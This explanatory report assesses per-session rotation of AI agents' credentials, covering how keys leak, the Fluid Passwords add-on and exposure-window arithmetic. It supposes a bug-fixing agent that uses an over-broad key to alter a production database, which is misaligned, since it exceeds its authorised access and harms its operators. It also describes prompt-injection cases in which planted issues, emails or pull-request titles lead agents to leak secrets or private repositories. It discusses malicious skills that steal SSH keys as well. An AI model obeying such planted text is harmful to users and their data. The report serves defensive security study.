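# Changing an AI agent's credentials at every session: how far it limits damage from leaked keys, and where it fails

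## How AI agents hold credentials and how these leak

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, choosing at each step which tool to call, such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. Many of these tools belong to services that require callers to prove they are authorized. A credential is any value that supplies this proof, such as a password, API key, token or private key. An agent that does much useful work usually holds several credentials, and a thief who copies one can often act as the agent until the service stops accepting it.

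Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. This shortens the exposure window, which is the time between a credential's theft and the point when it stops working. Fluid Passwords, a browser add-on from 2017, rotated website passwords unusually often, replacing a user's password after each login so that a leaked copy soon became useless. An operator could similarly change an AI agent's credentials at every session, meaning each continuous run on a task or each period between a login and a logout. The amount of damage this would prevent depends on what the agent holds and what the attacker has obtained.

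### One agent and its credentials

Suppose a software team runs an agent that fixes bugs. It reads reports in an issue tracker, edits code on a code-hosting site and calls a cloud service to run tests. The agent's model only takes in and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model as an agent, does everything else, including passing it inputs and executing its tool calls. When the model outputs a request for a bug report, the harness sends the request to the tracker with the right credential and passes the reply back to the model.

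The tracker is old and offers only a login page, so the harness needs a username and a password. The site checks them and returns a session cookie, a random string that the browser sends with every later request. Someone who steals the password can open a new session at any time, while someone who steals only the cookie can act inside the existing session until it ends.

The cloud service uses an API key, a long string that the provider generates and the harness sends with every request. The key usually requires no login step and often has no expiry date, so a copy made last year may still work.

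The code host supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. A team member logs in on the host's own page and approves a list of permissions, and the host then issues two tokens to the harness. The access token goes with each request and expires soon, perhaps after an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the harness uses it only to obtain new access tokens. A stolen access token therefore works only until it expires, but a thief with the refresh token can keep obtaining new ones. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, ChatGPT's connections to services such as GitHub, Google Drive and Outlook rely on OAuth permissions. Many services do not support OAuth, however, and Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives this as the reason many agent tools still ask users for long-lived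 API keys.

All of these are usually bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds a copy, from any machine. Some services can tie a token to a private key that stays in one computer's hardware, but Ganesan (2026) notes in *Agent Authenticator* that OAuth issues bearer tokens by default. Ganesan also notes that coding agents tend to inherit whatever credentials their developer already has, such as an SSH key for remote logins, a cloud profile, or a personal access token for GitHub (in effect an API key tied to one person's account). The agent can then do whatever the developer can, whether or not the task requires it.

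### Where the copies sit

The team's cloud API key probably starts out in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any program the agent launches normally inherits it. Otherwise the key is in a configuration file, often one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent one such tool, such as the issue tracker. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the setup guides of popular MCP servers show users how to write the key directly into this file, which developers then commit to version control along with their code. With a hosted agent, the key may be stored on someone else's computers. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes how customers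 who connect security products to Microsoft's Copilot hand over passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets, which Microsoft stores on its servers.

The model doesn't need to see the key for any of this. A separate process, called a credential broker, can keep the key from the whole agent by adding it to outgoing requests. In practice, keys end up in the model's context, the text it receives at each step, most commonly because a script prints them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226, picked out 3,156 that handled credentials in suspicious ways, and ran those in isolated containers with fake credentials that carried traceable markers. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, 437 of which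 leaked through carelessness. Leftover debugging output and similar exposures made up 73.5% of the faults in those careless skills. Printing a token is fairly harmless on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness captures whatever a script prints and passes it to the model. The token is then part of the conversation, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to extract it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token.

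A secret can spread from the agent's context into logs, caches and memory. Developers cannot easily see what happens between an agent's tool calls, so they equip MCP servers with detailed logs, error traces and temporary caches. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports privacy-leak risks in 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers (12.4%), counting all private information, not only credentials. Many agents also have a memory store, where the harness saves facts and past actions for later use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the theft of sensitive data from memory among the attacks it surveys. Some stores persist between sessions, so a key that the agent saved in one session may resurface during an unrelated task in a later session.

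The model may also copy a key into code it writes. GitGuardian found a leaked secret in 3.2% of public GitHub commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per thousand commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human programmers.

Shai-Hulud 2, an attack on software developers, showed how far such copies spread. Its malware hid in packages from npm, a public code library, and collected secrets from every machine that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets. Each secret that still worked appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine. Deleting one copy leaves the others usable, while rotating the secret disables them all at once, including any that the agent's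 own tools still depend on.

### Four kinds of compromise

Kim and colleagues classify attackers by whether they are outside the agent, at its input, or inside its components. Classifying them by what they still have after the credential changes is more useful for judging rotation, and it gives four distinct cases.

In the simplest case, the attacker has *a single copied value*. For example, someone on the team pushes a file containing the cloud API key to a public repository, and a stranger copies it. The stranger has no other access and learns nothing about later keys. The loss depends on what the key permits, how soon the stranger uses it and when it stops working.

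*A continuing leak* lets the attacker see whatever the agent reads for as long as the leak lasts. For example, an outsider might have access to the service that stores the agent's logs, which receives every tool result within seconds. This attacker cannot direct the agent, but can also read the replacement key if it passes through the same logs.

An attacker who uses *prompt injection* may never see a credential. In prompt injection, an agent reads text planted in its material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Kim and colleagues call the injection indirect when the text is in a web page or document that the agent will fetch, and direct when the attacker adds it to the user's own input. *Towards trustworthy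 agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which someone posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue opened its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The attacker never obtained the GitHub token, which the agent used on the attacker's behalf.

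*Control of the machine* is the worst case. The attacker runs code on the agent's computer with at least the agent's privileges, and can read its environment variables and files, watch new credentials arrive and perhaps alter the harness. Skills offer an easy way in, because many harnesses run them with the full rights of the user's account. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills. One, advertised for system administration tasks, copied the user's SSH private key, recorded keystrokes and opened a connection through which an outsider could issue commands.

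Attackers move between these positions. In the 2026 attacks known as "Comment and Control", which Ganesan also lists, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents and made them disclose their repositories' secrets, so an attacker who began by injecting instructions ended up with copies of the keys. Chen and colleagues tested for this by giving each skill content that contained an order to reveal the API key. In three such runs, 237 skills leaked at least once after leaking once or not at all in three ordinary runs. An attacker who starts with a stolen key may also be able to take over the machine, if it is a cloud key with broad permissions.

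A model may also misuse its access with no outside attacker involved. The bug-fixing agent, told to make the tests pass, might discover that its cloud key can also change the production database, and change it. The service would record an ordinary request with a valid key. Services cannot tell an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses, which Ganesan counts among the basic weaknesses of current arrangements. The remedy here is a key with fewer permissions, since the same model would receive any new key and could make the same mistake with it.

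### What agents use today

The most widely repeated figures on agents' credentials come from Astrix, a company that sells credential security for agents. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, reported that 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials. OAuth accounted for just 8.5%, while 53% depended on static keys, meaning API keys or personal access tokens that stay the same until someone replaces them. Skverer's team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring popular ones, and had a language model read each one's README file, which introduces the software and explains how to install it. Later accounts, including Ganesan's, give the sample as 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe closer to 3,700. In another 26.4% of cases, the language model could not tell which type of credential the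 server needed. Static keys account for about six in seven of the servers whose credential type it could identify. The method captures what authors tell users to do, which may differ from what companies run.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, probed running systems instead. They found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, of which 40.55% required no credential from callers, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% accepted a static token or API key. These figures cover what a caller must present to the server itself, whereas Skverer's mostly cover the credential that a server needs for the service behind it, such as GitHub. Results also vary between such scans. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues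 found. Static keys are clearly common, but nobody has a reliable figure for how common they are across all agents. They are common partly because the first MCP specification did not require authentication. OAuth became mandatory for servers reached over the web only in March 2025, by which time developers had been copying early examples that used personal access tokens and database passwords.

The other widely cited number is GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% on the year before. GitGuardian, which published the count, sells tools that detect leaked secrets. The count covers software of every kind, and not every secret an automated detector flags is a working credential. Only 24,008 of the secrets clearly belong to agents. These were in MCP configuration files, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Another result from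 the same report matters more for rotation. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, an exposure window of three years or longer.

By late 2026, agents with access to people's accounts had also become a consumer product. OpenAI's dots are assistants that keep working between conversations and act across a user's apps. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can now sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). 1Password says its service also works with other agents, including Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the model does not see a password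 that comes from 1Password, but the dot stays signed in until the website's session expires, and OpenAI's defences against prompt injection reduce the risk without removing it. Injected instructions could therefore use the open session even though the password stays hidden. OpenAI also requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, including changing a password, so a dot could not carry out the Fluid Passwords routine on its own.

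## How Fluid Passwords works and what its authors tested

Organizations made users change their passwords on a schedule for decades before Fluid Passwords. Under forced expiry, a system stops accepting a password after a set period, often one to three months, and the user has to choose another. One purpose was to protect against guessing. Sites usually store each password as a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can reverse directly, but a thief who steals the hash can test guesses against it. This testing once took months, so if passwords changed frequently, one could expire before the thief found it.

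The other purpose was to lock out a thief nobody had noticed. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, quote the usual case for expiry, which includes the caveat that expiry helps only against an attacker who wants to keep using the account, and does nothing against one who intends to do all the damage immediately. The same limit applies to changing an agent's credentials at every session.

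### Why forced expiry failed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether password expiry locks out an attacker who has learned an old password. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users change their passwords every three months. They cracked as many hashes as they could and, for 7,752 accounts, recovered at least one password that the user had later replaced. They listed the small edits people tend to make when changing a password, such as capitalizing a letter, raising a digit by one or repeating a final exclamation mark. Their algorithm learned from four fifths of the accounts which edits to try first, and they tested it on the remaining fifth.

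Starting from one old password, the most thorough version of the attack found a later one in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average for each password it broke. These figures assume the attacker can test guesses offline, for instance against a stolen hash. Against a live login page, which may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, a shorter list of 50 edits broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. People also repeated these kinds of edits, and the offline success rate rose to 63% among accounts whose owners had already changed an old password in one of these ways.

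The sample leans towards weak passwords because it leaves out about a quarter of accounts, which gave the researchers nothing to start from. Even if every password in those accounts had been unpredictable, the offline attack would still have worked on about 31% of all accounts. The attack also broke 40% of accounts in the fifth with the strongest passwords, compared with 22% in the second-weakest fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to do it again three months later.

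The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many organizations follow, recommended regular password changes in 2004 but said in 2017 that organizations should not require them. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and then make a predictable edit that an attacker can also make. The current revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibits services from requiring periodic changes, but says they must force a change when there is evidence of compromise. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024), which traces the change in advice between 2004 and 2017, found that password expiry was still common among 135 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada.

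NIST's explanation is about human habits, so it does not apply to software that picks each new value at random, because a thief who holds the old value learns nothing about the next one. However, the rule also suggests an alternative policy of changing a credential only when there is a sign that someone has stolen it. That policy takes less work and causes less disruption, but it fails when nobody notices the theft.

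### From login to stored password

*Fluid Passwords* (Farcasin, Guli and Chan-Tin, 2017) describes a Firefox add-on that changes passwords automatically. According to Apthorpe and colleagues, Farcasin had earlier surveyed members of a university, who considered even a 120-day expiry period too short, and had concluded that rapid expiry was unworkable for most people. Users of the add-on therefore only have to log in as usual.

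The add-on first looks for a login form, meaning a text field, a password field and a submit button. When the user submits the form, the add-on copies the username and password, then checks whether the login succeeded. Most sites return the user to the login page after a failure, so the add-on treats the login as successful if the next page has no login form. It also searches for phrases such as "invalid password". It acts only on sites whose password the user has already saved in Firefox's password manager.

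Next, the add-on must find the page where the site lets users change their password. If it has changed a password on this site before, it goes straight to the address stored in a file. Otherwise it ranks the links on the current page by their text. A link reading "change password" scores 100, "password" 8, "edit profile" 7 and "account" 3, down to "privacy" at 0. The add-on opens the highest-scoring link in a background tab and repeats the process on the new page. If no promising links remain, it returns to the previous page and tries the next best one there. It gives up after opening 20 pages. The authors added this backtracking because shops such as Amazon and eBay have so many links that the first version often got stuck. Some sites ask for the password again before showing the page, and the add-on then enters the one it copied.

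Fluid Passwords recognizes the password-change page by a form with three password fields, which normally take the current password, the new one and the new one repeated. It generates a random password, submits the form and saves the new value in Firefox's password manager. It then records the page's address and closes the extra tabs. At the next login, Firefox fills in the new password and Fluid Passwords changes it again.

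Each password has 12 characters drawn from a set of 94 (the digits, upper- and lower-case letters, and 32 symbols). Each random character adds log₂ 94 ≈ 6.555 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which every extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Twelve characters give about 78.7 bits, or roughly 4.8 × 10²³ possible passwords. An attacker testing a trillion guesses a second would need about 7,500 years on average to find the right one. Farcasin and colleagues round each character up to 7 bits and get a total of 84, which is slightly too high, but their conclusion that nobody will guess such a password still holds.

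The Fluid Passwords add-on was built to make 12-character passwords because some sites accepted nothing longer. NIST now requires at least 15 characters for a password that is a user's only proof of identity, and recommends that sites allow at least 64. A site that follows these rules and has no second login factor would reject every password the add-on makes.

The add-on provides two protections, which the paper does not separate. The first is a different random password for each site, which thieves who take a site's hashes will not be able to guess. An ordinary password manager can provide this without ever changing the password again. The second is replacing the password, which matters only when a thief obtains the password itself, perhaps because the site stored it in readable form or the user typed it into a fake page. An API key is usually long and random from the start, so an AI agent's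 operator would gain almost nothing from the first protection. The case for changing keys at every session therefore has to rest on the second.

### The test on 29 websites

Farcasin and colleagues selected 29 of the 100 most visited websites in December 2015 and reported that the add-on worked on 23 of them (79%). While the add-on was changing a password, Firefox used on average 1.48 percentage points more of the processor and 16.54 MB more memory. They published login times only for eBay, where the average rose from 6 to 15 seconds. These figures are for a first visit, when the add-on still has to search for the password-change page, and they expect later changes to add less overhead.

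The success rate would probably be lower on sites outside the test. The authors used the same websites to set the link scores and to test the add-on, so the test cannot measure how well the scores work elsewhere. The rate also leaves out seven sites that ask security questions before a password change, because the add-on could not answer them. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 23 of 36, or 64%. The authors also excluded 44 foreign-language sites, since the add-on reads only English links, and Google, where a new password forces people to log in again on their Android phones and tablets.

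The published results are also inconsistent. The results table lists 24 names under the heading for 23 working sites and four under failures, which makes 28 sites instead of 29. The 24 include Dropbox, but elsewhere the authors say the add-on fails there because Dropbox's form responds only to real keystrokes, which the script could not produce. Moving Dropbox to the failures and counting Google as a sixth would give exactly 23 successes and 6 failures, but the authors list Google among the sites they did not test. They also classify 30.7% of sites as simple, 19.3% as requiring a second login and 50% as complex. These percentages would fit 26 sites but not 29, since half of 29 is not a whole number. The exact success rate is therefore unreliable, but these errors do not change the general finding that a simple script could change passwords on most of the large English-language sites the authors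 tried.

The test also counted the sites where the add-on worked rather than the logins it caught, and it misses some logins even on those sites. The add-on needs a few seconds to attach itself to a page, and it does nothing if the user submits the form before then. The authors saw this happen when a password manager filled in the form and the user clicked at once. Most people would log in this way with Fluid Passwords, since few will memorize a random string. People who stay logged in for weeks would rarely trigger a password change.

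The test by Farcasin and colleagues supports the claim that frequent automatic password changes are feasible on some sites, but it did not measure how much harm they prevent. The researchers did not simulate a theft, estimate how quickly thieves use stolen passwords, or compare accounts with and without the add-on, and they left a user study for later. The claim that frequent changes reduce damage therefore rests on reasoning about the exposure window.

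### Limits the authors admit

The add-on cannot complete a password change when the site sends a confirmation code to the user's email or phone. It also cannot handle CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, which many banks show at login. After the add-on changes a password on a laptop, the user's other devices cannot log in without the new password, which the user has to look up in Firefox. Firefox Sync, which shares saved passwords between copies of the browser, solves this for devices that run Firefox. But anyone with the Sync password can then get all the others, and the add-on does not change the Sync password. Similarly, if two agents shared an API key and one replaced it, the other would lose access until it received the new key.

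A more serious weakness is that the add-on may give the user's password to an attacker. It enters the password into login forms it finds while searching, and one of the pages it opens may contain a fake form. The authors write that they "don't have a good solution" and rely on sites to keep malicious scripts off the pages that users see after logging in. Yet they rate the scheme as resistant to phishing, using a published checklist for comparing login methods.

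The authors concede on the same checklist that Fluid Passwords does not resist observation from inside the user's machine. Malware that can read the browser's memory or record what passes through a form would see each new password when the add-on created it. Fluid Passwords therefore mainly addresses the simplest of the four kinds of compromise that can affect an agent, in which a thief has copied one credential but cannot see the next.

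A thief who logs in with a stolen password can defeat rotation by changing the password first, since the page the add-on uses asks only for the current password and a new one. The owner's saved copy then stops working, and the add-on can't change the password again because it needs a valid login to start. A site could block the thief by sending a confirmation code to the owner's phone before accepting a change, but that would also block the add-on. The add-on therefore works on sites where a thief with only the password can take over the account. The lockout does at least reveal the theft, so a thief who wants to read someone's messages quietly for a year has reason not to cause one. That thief would lose access when the add-on changed the password at the next login.

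### Does it fail safely?

Farcasin and colleagues claim that the add-on "fails safely" because if it can't find the right page, it changes nothing and the old password still works. That is true of a failed search, but the old password also still works for any thief who has it. The researchers also say that every site they looked at had only one page for changing a password, so the add-on would not save a new password without also changing it on the site.

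This second argument does not cover sites that reject the new password. As the authors describe it, the add-on submits the form and then saves the new password without checking that the site accepted it. They acknowledge that some sites require at least one upper-case letter, one lower-case letter, one digit and one symbol, and that their generator ignores such rules. Rejections would be fairly common on those sites, because a random 12-character password from the generator's character set contains no digit about 26% of the time and lacks at least one of the four required types about 30% of the time. After a rejection, the site would still require the old password while Firefox held the new one, so the next login would fail. The authors do not report such a case. They plan to detect each site's requirements in future work, which would make rejections rarer but would not add the missing check.

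The opposite failure occurs if the site accepts the new password but the browser crashes before saving it. Any program that replaces a credential has to handle both cases.

### Automated password changes in browsers

Large companies have since built the same function into browsers and password managers, though with a different trigger. Google's *Fix your passwords in Chrome with a single tap* describes an early version, which used a Google Assistant technology to go through a site's pages for the user. Google announced a successor at its 2025 developer conference, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome previews feature to instantly change compromised passwords*. When someone signs in with a password that has appeared in a public data breach, Chrome may offer to replace it. If the user accepts, Chrome fills in the site's form in the background and saves the new password. Google's help page,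 *Automated password change*, says the feature uses generative AI and works only for adults in the United States, on a limited number of English-language sites.

Google's *Optimizations for Automated Password Change* also asks websites to remove much of the guesswork that Farcasin and colleagues had to program. It advises sites to redirect one standard address to their password page, so that a browser need not search through links. It also advises them to label the fields for the current and new passwords, state their length rules in the form's code, and show a confirmation or error message next to the form. Software could use this message to make the check that Fluid Passwords lacks.

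Apple's attempt shows how hard the task remains without such cooperation. In June 2026 Apple announced that its Passwords app would use AI to visit websites and replace weak or compromised passwords after a single tap. *Agentic Password Updates* (Tsai, 2026) collects two reviewers' results. Dan Moren let the app try 18 passwords it had identified as ones it could probably update, and it changed five. Jason Snell reported a success rate of about 8%. These were informal trials of unfinished software, but Apple evidently wasn't satisfied either. The feature disappeared from the fifth test version of iOS 27, and in September, days before the release, Apple confirmed on its website that the feature would come in a later update, according to *Apple says two iOS 27 features aren't coming until a 'future software update'* (Miller, 2026).

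That summer, Microsoft was still testing automatic replacement of weak passwords in a preview version of its Edge browser, as K (2026) reports in *Edge might automatically change your weak passwords soon*. Google was also still testing a button that lets its Gemini model replace weak and reused passwords, not only breached ones. When Android Authority's reporter tried the button for *Chrome could soon let Gemini auto-fix your bad passwords* (2026), Chrome stalled while signing in and then showed an error.

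All of these features respond to a password that is weak, reused or known to have leaked, and none replaces a sound password after every login. The companies have in effect adopted NIST's policy rather than that of Fluid Passwords. The poor results for Apple's feature also matter for any agent that logs in through a web page, as the bug-fixing agent does with its old issue tracker. If software can't complete the site's password-change form, the password will stay the same no matter how many sessions the agent runs.

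## Estimating how much damage rotation can prevent

Farcasin and colleagues argued that frequent password changes limit the harm from theft, but they did not estimate by how much. An estimate requires knowing how long the stolen credential keeps working and how long the thief waits before using it. The first can be calculated from the rotation schedule, but the second has to be measured, as two small experiments did for cloud keys in 2026.

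The arithmetic applies only to a thief who has copied a single value, not to one who can also read each replacement.

### How long a stolen credential keeps working

Suppose the team changes its bug-fixing agent's cloud API key every T hours, and a stranger copies the key at a random moment. The exposure window, which is the time left until the next change, is equally likely to be anything from zero to T hours, so it averages T/2. That is 30 minutes if the key changes hourly and 12 hours if it changes daily.

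Sessions vary in length, so a team that changes the key at every session will have irregular gaps between changes. Half of the average gap is then too low an estimate, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If X is the length of a gap and E[·] means the average over all gaps, the average exposure window is

E[X²] / (2E[X]).

The share of thefts that fall in a gap between rotations is proportional to the gap's length, x, and a key stolen during that gap stays valid for another x/2 on average. The formula squares x because it multiplies these two quantities.

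For example, the agent might run in nine short sessions an hour apart and then stand idle over a holiday weekend, giving nine gaps of 1 hour and one of 91 hours. The average gap is 10 hours and the average of X² is (9 × 1² + 91²)/10 = 829, so the average window is 829/(2 × 10) = 41.45 hours. This is much longer than half the average gap, 5 hours, because 91% of random thefts fall in the long gap, where the key has 45.5 hours left on average.

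A maximum age for the key removes most of this problem. If the team also changed the key whenever it became 10 hours old, the long gap would split into nine gaps of 10 hours and one of 1 hour. The average window would fall to 4.55 hours, but the team would have to change the key nine more times.

Many real thefts happen early in a session rather than at a random moment. For example, a script that prints an access token when the agent logs in leaks the token at the start of the session. The stolen token then works for almost all of T, about twice the average for a theft at a random moment.

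How long a stolen key works also depends on whether the harness changes it at the start or the end of a session. Suppose an agent works from nine to ten every morning, and its key leaks at some point during that hour. If the harness changes the key once a day at nine, the stolen copy works until nine the next day, or 23.5 hours on average. If the harness instead disables the key once a day at ten, the stolen copy works for 30 minutes on average.

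### What the thief's delay changes

A thief who waits may find that the key no longer works. Let T be the time between key changes, and D the time between the theft and the thief's first attempt to use the key. The attempt fails if the key changes before it is made. For a theft at a random moment, the chance of this is D/T when D is shorter than T, and 100% otherwise.

| Thief's delay | Key changes every 10 minutes | Every hour | Every day |
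|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 15% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 13.3% | 0.6% |
| 37 minutes | 100% | 61.7% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table gives the share of stolen keys that have stopped working before the thief first tries them. Hourly rotation does almost nothing against a thief who acts within 90 seconds. To stop even half of such thieves, the harness would have to change the key every three minutes. But if someone finds a month-old backup of the agent's configuration file, daily rotation is enough to make every key in it useless.

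The value of rotation also depends on how the harm builds up. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) gives two loss functions that represent the extremes. In one, the defender loses a fixed amount if the attacker gets in before the next key change. In the other, the loss grows in proportion to the time the attacker has access.

We can treat the loss as fixed when a single request does all the harm, such as deleting a database or downloading a customer list. Rotation prevents this loss only if the key changes before the thief first uses it. The share of losses prevented is therefore D/T, where D is the delay between the leak and the first use, and T is the time between key changes. With hourly changes and a 90-second delay, 97.5% of these losses still occur.

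When a thief uses the agent's key to call paid AI models at the team's expense, the loss grows over time, and every call needs a working key. If keys change every T minutes and the thief first uses a stolen key D minutes after taking it, a share 1 − D/T of stolen keys still work at first use. Those keys have (T − D)/2 minutes left on average, so the average usable time across all stolen keys is (T − D)²/(2T). With hourly changes and a 90-second delay, the average is 28.5 minutes. If the team would otherwise have taken 30 days to notice the bill, hourly rotation prevents more than 99.9% of the cost. The same schedule against the same thief can therefore prevent nearly all of the harm or nearly none of it, depending on whether the loss grows over time or happens at first use.

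A single request made with a stolen key can start a loss that keeps growing after the key is changed. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an intrusion into an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The attackers used stolen credentials to run AI models and to start a computer with graphics processors that would have cost the victim $23,600 a month. Changing the stolen key would stop the attackers from running models with it, but the computer would keep costing about $32 an hour until somebody noticed it and shut it down.

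A thief can also use a stolen key to gain access that no longer depends on that key. According to Sysdig, the security company that investigated this intrusion, the attackers found the credentials in a public storage folder, altered a program that had more rights than they did, and moved through 19 identities within the account. Their altered code was running eight minutes after the theft, and from then on they could stay beyond the original key's exposure window. Qualys' *The Sub-10-Minute Cloud Takeover* (2026) describes a separate campaign in November 2025, in which attackers with stolen AWS credentials first looked up how many machines the account was allowed to run, and had cryptocurrency-mining software working within ten minutes.

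An estimate based on the exposure window is realistic only for a key that cannot create other credentials, grant permissions or start machines. For a cloud key with broad rights, a few minutes of access may be as useful to a thief as a few months.

### How soon thieves use stolen keys

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment on servers of the kind that run AI applications. For five days in May 2026, the researchers left decoy AWS keys in files where such applications usually keep their credentials. Each decoy raised an alert when someone used it, so the researchers could measure the time between an outsider reading the file and the first call to AWS.

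In six cases this took between 30 and 105 seconds, and in four of them less than 90. In a seventh it took 37 minutes, perhaps because the thief's software put the key in a queue. In the earliest case, one machine requested 1,139 different file addresses in 19 seconds and found a key at one of them. Another machine on the same network was using the key between 28 and 48 seconds after the first machine read the file. A person could hardly have copied the key and tried it in that time, so the process was almost certainly automatic.

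Three of the six fast cases passed through the same group of machines, so the six represent perhaps four separate operations. The delays also cover only thieves who used a key. Of the operators who searched specifically for AWS credential files, 22.2% tried a key against AWS, a higher rate than among those who searched more generally. The figures show that some thieves act within two minutes, but not what share of all stolen keys are tried that quickly.

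A month later, Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) tested a different kind of leak. The experimenter placed working AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made 15 repositories public for each of five lengths of time, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came 6 minutes after its repository became public, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. No outsider reached the keys that were public for 60 seconds.

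These delays are longer partly because Codatus started timing at publication, so its figures include the time outsiders took to find the key, while CyberDesserts started timing when an outsider read it. The experimenter, who posts as peternovakdev, had expected 60 seconds to be enough and suspected that repositories switched to public are slow to appear in GitHub's feed of recent activity. A key pushed to a repository that is already public may be easier to find. In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) pushed a test string to GitHub once a minute for a day, and it appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds.

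Very few visitors in the Codatus experiment did anything that would have hurt a real owner. Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation on two machines was responsible for 126 of these uses, and it only checked with AWS whether each key still worked. Eight more came from a single machine running a common secret-scanning tool, and the remaining five came from a visitor who listed the account's computers and database tables. The visitors in the CyberDesserts experiment also began by checking whose account they had, though one of them then spent six minutes testing whether the key could reach storage, email and notification services. Outsiders therefore often check a key first and do damage minutes later or not at all, which gives rotation slightly more time than D suggests.

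Rotation is better at stopping later uses of a leaked key than the first. In the Codatus experiment, the busiest operation kept re-checking its keys for a day, and 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again. CyberDesserts recorded a use at least 17 hours after it had shut its servers down, from machines that had never contacted those servers, so somebody had evidently passed the key on. Changing the key every hour would probably not have stopped the first check in either experiment, but it would have stopped anyone who received the key later that day.

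Both publishers have reasons to stress the danger. Codatus was preparing to sell a service that warns customers when a repository becomes public, and CyberDesserts writes about security for a living. Both also used AWS keys, which have a recognizable format and which thieves can quickly turn into money. A thief might take much longer to find a use for a password to the bug-fixing agent's old issue tracker, but nobody seems to have measured that delay.

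There is little or no delay when the same program steals a credential and uses it. Ganesan describes how the Shai-Hulud malware used the npm and GitHub tokens it stole to publish copies of itself in packages each victim maintained, infecting more developers. Nobody had to look at a token before the malware used it, so D was probably close to zero, although Ganesan gives no timings. One successful publication was enough to do the harm, and replacing the token afterwards did not remove the infected package.

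Ganesan attributes the worm's success to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Rotating them more often would not have helped much, because rotation always leaves a working token on the machine for the malware to find. A developer whose token existed only for the few minutes of a release would have been much safer, since the worm would usually have found nothing it could use. But the malware also collected thousands of other secrets it did not use immediately, and rotation would have limited how long those stayed useful.

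### How long leaked keys stay valid without rotation

The benefit of rotation also depends on how quickly owners would otherwise notice leaks and disable the keys. If they did so within an hour, changing keys at every session would add little, but the available evidence suggests that they take far longer.

Meli and colleagues tracked secrets that developers had published on GitHub in 2018. About 6% disappeared within an hour of the researchers finding them and 12% within a day, but 81% were still public after 16 days. Developers who deleted a secret still left it in the repository's history, where anyone could look it up.

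A more recent study, *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), searched the code that about 10 million websites sent to visitors' browsers in September 2025. It found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including AWS, OpenAI, GitHub and the payment company Stripe. Using older copies of the pages, it estimated that the keys had been visible for 12 months on average and 60 months at most.

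The 12-month average has the same bias as the irregular sessions described above. A search on one date is more likely to catch a key that stays up for years than one that its owner removes after a day, so the average overstates how long a typical leak lasts. But it also counts only the time up to the search, which understates the duration because most of these keys stayed up afterwards. The data do not show which error is larger.

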